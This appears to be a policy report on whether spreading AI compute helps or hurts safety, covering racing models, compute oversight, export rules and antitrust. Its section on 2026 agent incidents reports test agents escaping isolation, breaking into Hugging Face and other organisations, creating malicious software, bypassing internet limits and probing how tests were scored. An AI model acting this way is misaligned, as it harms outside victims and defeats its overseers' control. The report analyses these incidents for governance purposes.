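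These results depend on some strong assumptions. The prize for winning is fixed, so a developer with an unbeatable lead gains nothing by improving its model further. A real company would expect a better model to earn more, and might keep improving it. Developers also can't enter or leave the race, although public compute might affect safety by letting new developers enter. The equations are too difficult to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values rather than proving them.

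The result about prices applies best to a remedy that makes accelerators cheaper for every laboratory, such as an order that opens Nvidia's CUDA software to competing chips. It has little bearing on NAIRR, whose users aren't racing for the prize. Canada's support for Cohere looks more like a modest subsidy to a developer behind the leaders. Such a subsidy is unpromising if *θ* is high, though C$240 million won't bring Cohere close enough to threaten the leaders. The UK's guarantee of compute for the AI Security Institute should be safer than either, because it supports testing rather than a competing model.

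In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary, Jensen doubts that changing the price of compute is a promising way to improve safety. He thinks conditional subsidies, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably work much better.

### How dangerous capabilities spread

Even a group that never joins the race may eventually be able to build something dangerous. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the number of such groups grows whether or not governments spread compute, because chips perform more calculations per dollar over time and better algorithms need fewer calculations. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

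This lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect). It also means the same budget buys a better model than before, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues collected figures showing that the calculations per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, while the compute needed for a given image classifier halved every nine months. Together, these changes make each dollar about 45 times as effective after three years. If language models improved at the same rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost a little over $2 million three years later. But a company that still spent $100 million could train its new model with the equivalent of about 45 times as much compute.

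Large developers have also been raising their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens their lead. They keep more of their algorithms secret, too. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4's in 2023. A smaller developer can catch up when extra performance stops being useful, as happened years ago with software that reads handwritten digits.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that others will acquire them later. This delay gives society time to prepare. For example, a leading laboratory could use its best model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This would work less well in biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for a disease that a slightly weaker one had helped design.

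Spreading compute shortens this preparation time. If each dollar becomes about 3.6 times as effective every year, a group that receives ten times its usual compute reaches a given capability about 1.8 years sooner. The release or theft of model weights shortens preparation time much more, because whoever gets the weights doesn't have to pay to train the model.

Pilz and colleagues therefore favour overseeing the largest users of compute, but expect this to contain the worst risks only for a time. They also note that some dangerous models may need very little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 required. Anyone could rent a single H100 and do that much computation in about three days for less than $200. Neither limiting frontier compute to a few holders nor refusing to build a public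 cluster would prevent this.

### The case against a single project

The racing models seem to favour having one frontier project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this idea from the point of view of people who take catastrophic risks seriously. It concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain.

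Forethought notes that a single Western project would still compete with China. Combining Western compute might give the US a larger lead, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous steps. But China might respond by centralizing its own development or trying harder to steal the American models. American politicians might also find it harder to slow down a project they had justified as a race against China.

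In the simplest version of the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 produce a disaster risk of 60 percent. Replacing them with two national projects that regard each other's success as a catastrophe lowers the risk only to 50 percent. The enmity figures are invented, but the example shows how greater hostility could cancel much of the benefit of having fewer teams.

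Forethought also points out that competition doesn't always make developers careless. Companies examine each other's models for flaws and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulation can discourage some of the worst shortcuts without eliminating competitors. Teams inside one large project might still race one another.

A single project could be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, and the government would probably help. But it would attract more determined attackers, and a successful theft would give them the best model in the West. Forethought, which says it has no special expertise in security, thinks the US government could protect several projects well enough.

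Forethought worries most about concentrated power. If one project had the only frontier models, few outsiders would have the skill to detect misconduct, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to the people in charge. The project would have less commercial reason to offer its best models to everyone else. It would also work closely with the government, so fewer independent institutions could resist an attempt to seize power. A constitution could limit the project's powers, but Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would reliably restrain the project once it became very powerful.

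How convincing this is depends on how likely someone thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts that risk below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might reasonably accept a much greater danger of dictatorship to reduce it. The project's design matters too. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at development through a collaboration between governments, in which no single country would need complete control.

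Forethought's argument supports having several frontier projects, but it doesn't follow that fifteen would be better than five. With five independent laboratories, rivals can already examine each other's models and customers can already go elsewhere. A sixth would help a little with both, but each additional laboratory is also another target for thieves. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a strong reason to oppose centralization, but a weaker reason to help more companies reach the frontier.

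### Resilience instead of restricted access

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject more of the safety case than Forethought does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, much as electricity did, and that ordinary policy can handle most of its risks. They think governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of limiting who can build powerful AI.

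They see races to the bottom on safety as an old problem with well-known solutions. Such races were common in mining, meatpacking and aviation, where companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. Regulation reduced the problem by making companies pay for accidents or meet safety standards. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which was cautious, pulled ahead. Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and safety problems contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit.

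Car crashes are an easy case, though, because everyone can see which car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went less well, since it is much harder to prove that a particular feed harmed someone. The comparison also holds only if society survives the early accidents and learns from them, whereas the racing models concern a first disaster so large that nobody gets another chance to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Armstrong and colleagues mainly because they consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk.

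Their argument about single points of failure doesn't depend on that judgement. If thousands of applications use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, just as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restricting development to a few companies also means that only their employees get the deep access some safety research requires. Restriction can also fail suddenly if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

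In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by at most a few months. They argue that if restrictions gain so little time, governments should use it to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help against bioweapons whether or not the weapons' makers used AI.

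They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, and write that AI has no such physical bottleneck. This is right about copying existing models but less convincing about training new frontier ones, because the supply of chips is concentrated. Their argument therefore works better against banning open-weight models than against monitoring the largest training runs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that competition and open model releases, which would help if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for a subsidy to a new frontier laboratory, since a government can stop paying it, but less reassuring for open models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

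### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

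Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent got around an internet restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

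Both companies had a great deal of compute, money and expertise, so concentration did not prevent these failures. That counts against any proposal that assumes a few large laboratories will be careful because they are large. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified the attackers as its own agents, so a regulator that watched only the owners of compute might have learned about it later than the victim did.

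But the incidents don't show that wider access would have been safer. Agents this capable existed at only a few laboratories, so such incidents were bound to happen there first, as Pilz and colleagues would expect. If ten laboratories had been running similar agents, there might have been more attacks. Suppose each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in a year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one incident is then 41 percent with five laboratories and 65 percent with ten. New laboratories might have weaker security, though they might also learn from OpenAI's mistakes.

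We also can't tell from the published accounts how much racing contributed. They describe agents escaping from tests and badly set up tests, and either could happen in a company under no pressure. Haste may well have played a part, but showing that would take evidence about staffing, deadlines and rejected precautions. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, even though its rivals could have used the time to catch up. This is some evidence that competition doesn't always prevent companies from being cautious, but the pause came after the damage, when OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny.

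Small laboratories would have to run similar agents for some time before anyone could compare their record with that of large ones. Even then, the useful figure would be the number of serious incidents relative to how much each laboratory used its agents. A small company with no reported incidents might have run fewer tests or noticed fewer of its incidents.

### Frontier training and research compute

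Much of the disagreement is easier to settle if we separate spreading frontier-scale compute from spreading research-scale compute, the kind that NAIRR offers. Only frontier-scale compute lets its owner train a model that competes with the best in the world. The models of racing apply to spreading compute at that scale, and they are a reason for governments to be wary of paying for new frontier competitors.

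Few new companies will reach that scale even if nobody stops them. FutureSearch compared several newer laboratories with the leaders and forecast their resources at the end of 2028. Its best estimate for any of them was about one gigawatt of computing capacity, compared with the ten gigawatts planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. A sixth or seventh serious competitor is possible, but many more than that looks unlikely.

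Research-scale compute adds almost nothing to the race and can make it easier to oversee. A university group with its own accelerators can examine an open-weight model and repeat a laboratory's safety experiments without asking a company for machine time. The group might also discover a method that makes models more capable, since safety research and other AI research overlap. That is a drawback, but a large laboratory would be best placed to use the discovery and might well have made it soon anyway.

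Some proposals fall between the two kinds. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), want new public-interest institutions that work at the frontier and responsibly share what they learn, without always releasing their models. They observe that policymakers currently depend on expert advice from the companies they are trying to regulate. Such an institution would have no product to launch, so it should feel less pressure to hurry than a company. But if it trained frontier models, the laboratories might see it as another rival, and there would certainly be one more target for thieves. An institution that only studied other developers' models would avoid most of this problem, provided the laboratories gave it enough access.

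The boundary between research and frontier compute also moves. A public cluster's effect on racing depends on its size relative to the leaders' machines, so a cluster that never grows soon stops mattering to the race. But the same cluster can train more capable, and potentially more dangerous, models as algorithms improve. If language-model algorithms improved as quickly as those for image recognition did, Isambard-AI could match the result of a 530-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days three years later.

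## Whether compute can be spread out and still be overseen

Most ways of spreading compute would still let a government see who trains the largest models, provided it knows where the big clusters are and how much each customer uses. If it also wants to stop a training run, somebody has to be able to cut off the machines. Adding users to an existing machine hardly affects oversight, because the same operator keeps the records. Adding owners means more companies to check, which costs money but looks manageable. Oversight gets much harder when frontier-scale machines belong to many countries whose governments don't share information.

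### Which kinds of spreading disturb oversight

| Policy | New owners of large machines | What changes for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| More users on an existing machine, as with NAIRR | None | The operator has more customers, nearly all of them far below any reporting threshold |
| Nondiscrimination obligation | None at first | Different customers get the chips, but the same provider keeps the records |
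| Structural separation | None or one | A laboratory's use of its parent's machines becomes a sale to an outside customer |
| Growth of smaller cloud companies | Several | There are more companies to register and inspect |
| New public clusters | One per cluster | A public body has to report, sometimes to its own government |
| Sovereign compute in many countries | Many | Each government holds only part of the information |

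We can roughly estimate the maximum number of owners who could each complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Such a run needs about 69 million H100-hours, or around 32,000 H100s for the full 90 days. Dividing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 into clusters of that size would have produced about 600 clusters. The real number was lower because many chips were in smaller clusters and others in much larger ones. An agency like those that supervise banks could oversee even 600 owners.

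But the world's stock of compute has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, so the same calculation gives about 2,000 clusters a year later. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more ordinary businesses. Better algorithms, though, are a reason to lower the threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year.

Chipmaking would stay concentrated no matter who owned the finished chips, so a government could also monitor chips where they are made. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and auditors could check its location against the registry. A hundred new cloud companies would add entries to the registry, but the chips would still come from a few factories. Most chips could be left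 out of the registry, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022. But it is still unclear how to mark chips cheaply without damaging them.

The US already controls some advanced chips through the companies that make them. Under an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US has approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel, among other places, can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Overseeing chipmaking can therefore obstruct the spread of chip design, since a new Israeli competitor to Nvidia would need US permission before it could get its chips made.

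### Know-your-customer rules for every large provider

The most developed proposal for keeping track of many owners is modeled on banking rules. US banks have to verify their customers' identities, watch for unusual activity and report suspicious cases to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out very large amounts of compute.

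Under their scheme, the government sets a threshold in FLOP. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP without looking at its code or data. For example, a customer would need about 28 million H100-hours to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed.

As a customer approaches the threshold, the provider checks its registration, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). The provider also asks what the compute is for, checks the names against sanctions lists, and reports any customer that fits a profile the government considers high-risk. It then keeps records and watches for changes of use, such as when a customer that said it was serving a chatbot seems to be training a model. Egan and Heim would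 have the Commerce Department run the scheme.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give providers a wider role. Besides keeping records and verifying customers, providers would protect models from theft and sometimes cut off customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably distinguish training from inference and measure how much compute each takes, using information they already have. But without looking at a customer's code and data, a provider can't currently tell what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a required safety test. A regulator can therefore use know-your-customer rules to identify which developers to question, but not to determine whether their models are safe.

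If the rules covered only outside customers, they would miss some of the largest users of compute. Google DeepMind trains on Google's own machines, and Meta's lab trains on Meta's. Heim and colleagues would count this internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid the duties by claiming to have no customers. The same reasoning applies to a public operator, because a training run carries the same risk when a government pays for the chips.

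Egan and Heim expect the compliance burden to be light because very few customers would reach the threshold. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but banks check millions of people. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a single 10²⁶ FLOP run would bring a cloud provider more than $170 million. If a small provider spent $2 million a year on compliance, that would be little more than 1 percent of the revenue from one such run. A provider with no customers near the threshold would need little more than a usage meter and a form.

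Oversight costs the government money too. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million, including money for 350 staff, to the US agency that now collects banks' reports. An office for compute could be far smaller, but it would need staff who could tell whether a provider's figures made sense, and more of them as the number of providers grew.

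A customer might also divide its work among several providers so that none saw the total. Egan and Heim would let providers compare records to prevent this, but they note that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and they ask the government to publish guidance. It would be simpler for each provider to report large customers to the regulator, which could add up the figures without Amazon and Microsoft having to discuss their customers with each other.

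The power to cut off customers is harder to reconcile with AI Now's aims. Amazon would be checking laboratories that compete with its own models and with Anthropic, in which it has invested. The FTC's study showed that a cloud provider can obtain commercially sensitive information through its partnerships. A safer design would separate compliance staff from the provider's model business and allow a cut-off only if a regulator or court ordered it, with a right of appeal. Spreading compute across providers would also help, because a laboratory that one provider treated unfairly could move to another.

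Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the proposals apply only to providers with very large machines and to customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That is plausible as long as the threshold stays high. They leave detailed antitrust analysis to others.

### The rules in late 2026

The US came close to adopting a scheme like this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. It also required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and anyone who acquired a very large cluster to disclose its location and total computing power. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The cluster requirement would have suited a world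 with many owners, because it applied to the machine regardless of who was renting it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule for cloud providers.

The US now has a know-your-customer rule with a narrower purpose. US export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The export rule of November 2026 aims to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

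The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. Running for a year at 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s could complete a training run of nearly 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit applies to the combined power of linked data centres, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so dividing the machines among several buildings makes no difference.

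Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre won't answer, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must also ask about customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

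The rule shows that a government can impose duties on thousands of chip owners abroad by attaching those duties to the chips. A European gigafactory full of Nvidia chips could face the same questions as a private data centre in Singapore. But the duties depend on where customers come from, not on what they are building. An American or French laboratory could rent 100,000 accelerators without triggering the licence requirement, so the rule does little to monitor the frontier developers that most safety proposals are about.

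The rule's legal basis may also be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, previously advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. It is taking comments on the rule until 18 January 2027.

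Compute thresholds that apply to developers don't depend on who owns the machines. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whether they own their machines, rent them or get them from a government. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

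The AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, so a government that trained a large model and released it in the EU would have the same duties. However, the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, which could exclude some work on public machines. Apertus is below the threshold anyway.

The weakness of developer thresholds is that regulators depend on developers to report honestly. This is largely why Heim and colleagues want reports from compute providers. If a laboratory reported a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its provider had billed it for ten times as much compute, a regulator would have reason to question the report. The AI Act does not require such reports from cloud providers, so the Commission has no routine way to make this comparison.

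### Conditions on public machines

A public operator already knows much more about its users than a cloud provider does, because users have to describe their projects to get time on a machine. But NAIRR's review criteria don't include whether the resulting model could be dangerous.

Sastry and colleagues think nearly all academic and nonprofit users would put subsidized compute to good use. But they argue that it still needs oversight, because poorly supervised public funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. An operator could add a safety review for its largest jobs, in which applicants would explain what their model might be able to do, how they would test it and whether they planned to release it.

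The usual thresholds would be useless for this purpose. All 456 H100s at the University of Illinois, running on one job for a year, would complete about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no NAIRR project could approach 10²⁶. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. Reaching that threshold takes about 69,000 H100-hours, more than most NAIRR projects get, though a large one could get that much.

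The 1,360 newer accelerators on NAIRR's public machines could complete at most about 170 jobs of that size a year. If two experts each spent two days reviewing every job, the reviews would take about 680 working days a year, or the time of three full-time staff. The actual workload would be much smaller, since few large projects use biological data. Most researchers would notice no difference, although those whose jobs were reviewed might wait longer for compute.

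Such a review would keep public money from funding an obviously reckless project, but would do little else. Anyone can rent 69,000 H100-hours from a private company for about $170,000, which is too little compute to trigger a know-your-customer rule set at frontier scale.

### Separation and responsibility for safety

Vipra and Myers West claim that structural separation would clarify who is responsible for safety, and this argument applies well to monitoring. When DeepMind trains on Google's machines, any report about its use of compute comes from a company that wants DeepMind to succeed. If DeepMind were independent, Google would bill it under a contract, and a regulator could compare the two companies' records. Google would still want to keep a large customer happy, and it would have a stronger reason to protect DeepMind if it kept some of DeepMind's shares. But each company would risk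 a penalty if it gave a false report and the other told the truth.

Separation could, however, make it harder to decide who is to blame for a security failure. Suppose thieves copied a DeepMind model from one of Google's data centres. Today Google would be responsible for both the data centre and the model. After a separation, the two companies might dispute whether DeepMind's careless passwords or Google's network was at fault. Heim and colleagues stress that providers and developers share responsibility for security, and that a provider's protections can fail if the developer is careless. A separation law would therefore have to specify what each company was responsible for.

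One argument against separation is that it would also split up a company's safety work. DeepMind's researchers might lose easy access to Google's security engineers, and the two companies might hesitate to discuss a problem that could end in a lawsuit. The worry is reasonable, but selling DeepMind as a whole would keep its own safety team together. Heim and colleagues also note that laboratories sharing a provider all benefit from its security spending, so an independent DeepMind could still buy much of that protection. The objection would be stronger if a government divided one laboratory into two, because each would need its own safety experts, who are scarce. Even then, Sastry and colleagues suggest that several institutions trying different approaches to safety might learn faster than one. No government has separated a leading laboratory from its cloud business, so there is no direct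 evidence either way.

### Public compute for safety research

Spreading compute can also improve oversight by letting more people study how models work. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the NSF, lets researchers examine large open-weight models remotely. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes the numbers inside a model as it runs, and NDIF runs the program on a shared copy. Commercial services usually return only a model's answers, which aren't enough for this kind of research.

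Sharing a large model greatly reduces the cost of studying it. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 11 of them, or two standard servers with eight each. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West put the price of one such server at $300,000 to $400,000. NDIF lets many groups use the same copy without buying anything. They have used it to investigate how models store facts and produce answers, though it is too early to say how much such findings will reduce the risks of frontier models.

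The UK's AI Security Institute tests closed models mainly through access the laboratories provide, so its guaranteed time on national machines matters most for studying open-weight models and developing new tests. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Researchers could apply for grants and for Amazon cloud credits, which were worth up to £5 million in total. At $2.50 an hour, the full £5 million would buy roughly 2.7 million accelerator-hours, or about 4 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. That is a lot for academics, but it means part of a government's safety programme runs on computing time donated by a company.

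NAIRR also supports some safety research, but its contribution is difficult to judge because there is no official count. A simple improvement would be for every public programme to publish the hours it gives to safety projects and the papers or tools that result.

### Deciding who gets compute

Sastry and colleagues also discuss how governments could steer AI by deciding who gets compute. They present these ideas as options to explore, not recommendations. Some of the options would spread compute, and others would concentrate control of it.

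One option is to give more compute to work that makes society safer, such as AI that finds and repairs software flaws. A government could pay for hospitals and small companies to use these defensive tools, or require developers to publish tools they built with subsidized compute. Sastry and colleagues caution that compute does little good without people who know how to use it. They also note that many economists would rather give people money than a particular product.

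Compute could also be spread to help poorer countries, which have very few AI data centres. Building them would take years of investment in electricity, water and training, so Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some existing capacity for these countries at a discount in the meantime. This is the easiest way of spreading compute internationally to oversee, because it adds users without adding owners. But it would leave those users dependent on foreign companies, which is the problem sovereign compute is supposed to solve.

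The more drastic proposals aim to control the pace of AI. A government could limit how many AI chips manufacturers make each year, but this would raise prices and hurt the users who already struggle to afford compute. One or more governments could instead buy most new advanced chips at market prices and release them gradually. If the managers of this "compute reserve" thought AI was advancing too fast, they might fill only half of its orders for six months and keep the remaining chips for less risky uses. They could favour universities and small companies, so the reserve might spread access to compute while centralizing the power to grant it. The reserve would also need an enormous budget to buy chips that quickly lose value.

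Sastry and colleagues warn that all this could give governments too much power. A company might persuade officials to deny chips to its rivals, and an oppressive government could deny them to its critics. They say their idea for a joint international project could, in the worst case, let an illegitimate government monopolize AI. AI Now objects to private control of compute, but a single public gatekeeper could be just as hard to avoid.

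Monitoring has dangers beyond exposing personal data. A regulator that collected every laboratory's plans would be an attractive target for spies, and staff who left to join a competitor could take secrets with them. A leak might speed up the AI race by showing other developers what was possible.

To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from oversight, collect as little information as possible, and control compute in advance only where the potential harm is too great to put right afterwards. They also want legal safeguards such as court review, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors and public reports. These safeguards fit well with spreading compute, because most new users would be too small to monitor. However, they would slow oversight, which could matter if a regulator had only days to stop a dangerous run.

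### Many governments with frontier machines

None of these designs works well if several governments own frontier-scale machines and keep their use secret. A know-your-customer rule makes the owner of a machine report to the government, so a government that owns the machine would be reporting to itself. Military data centres would be especially hard to oversee, since few governments would let foreigners inspect them.

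Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that spreading compute to many states could make it harder to coordinate on responsible use. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. If the UK, India and France each had a machine capable of frontier training, each country's regulator might be competent and still not know whether the other two countries were preparing a dangerous run. Each country might then assume the worst and hurry. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles pressured the US to build more of its own.

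A chip registry would help by showing roughly how much compute each country had, but it wouldn't show how that compute was being used. Sastry and colleagues hope chips could eventually produce secure logs that would let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model or its data. Much of this technology is still at an early stage, and governments would also have to agree on who inspects whom.

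The US could try to fill the gap alone by widening its export rule, since American companies design so many of the world's AI chips. But other governments are buying sovereign compute partly to escape American control, and they may not want to tell the US who uses it. They would more readily accept an equal exchange of information, but the US would then have to disclose what its own laboratories were training.

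## Competition law and agreements between laboratories on safety

Laboratories could also agree among themselves to ease the pressure to race, for example by all slowing down. However, competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so the strict enforcement that AI Now wants could hinder such agreements. In September 2026 leaders of four major laboratories publicly backed a slower pace of development, and within a week some of their customers had sued the companies.

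### How US law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". It doesn't stop a laboratory from slowing down on its own, because that involves no agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could be illegal per se because it takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

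Safety might not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant can't argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any deal.

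Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies choose not to. A laboratory's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court.

Before acting, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion to learn whether the agency expects to challenge their plan. But these often take months, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes, and they don't bind private plaintiffs. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge formal joint research projects by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to actual losses if the companies notify the government. The Act is little help to an engineer who has just found a dangerous flaw and wants to call a rival company about it.

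The Justice Department and the FTC also used to publish general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, saying they were no longer reliable. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation on AI and concluded that several could infringe the article.

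The EU lets companies try to justify any agreement, even a limit on output. They have to show that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause that every leading laboratory joined would do the most for safety but would be the least likely to meet the last condition. The EU's highest court has separately accepted some restrictions that serve a public interest, such as the Dutch bar's rules for lawyers. However, it ruled in 2023 that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

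Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to limit what they do for the public. Several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Laboratories that agreed on a maximum level of safety testing would run a similar legal risk. The risk would be much lower if they agreed on a minimum and each remained free to do more.

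### Legal risk by type of cooperation

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical warnings from discussions of what companies will build and when they will release it. Together with Felstead's analysis, this suggests the following rough ranking under US law, though the details of an agreement could change the result:

| Cooperation | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
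| Sharing reports of incidents and flaws | Low | Technical warnings reveal little about prices or plans |
| Common test standards | Low to moderate | Large laboratories could write tests that keep rivals out |
| Giving selected companies early access to a model | Moderate | Excluded companies may allege a boycott |
| Separate contracts with an auditor who can order pauses | Moderate to high | One laboratory's failed test can stop its rivals' work |
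| Joint delay of a release | High | It limits what customers can buy |
| Agreed cap on training | High | It limits innovation |

Cybersecurity offers a good precedent for laboratories sharing incident reports. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote similar protection into law the following year. A report explaining how OpenAI's agents got out of their test in July 2026 would resemble this kind of information, as long as it left out launch dates and training budgets.

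Test standards need more care because they can affect when a rival's model reaches the market, as aicentral argues in *The "Safety" Cartel*. A laboratory might push for a test that its own model passes easily. Open membership and independent technical staff would reduce this risk.

Even cooperation on security can exclude competitors. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of companies access to its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their software. ProMarket objected that 40 powerful firms were sharing technical information in private and could make their products safer before outsiders could. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have answered this complaint but also given attackers the same tool.

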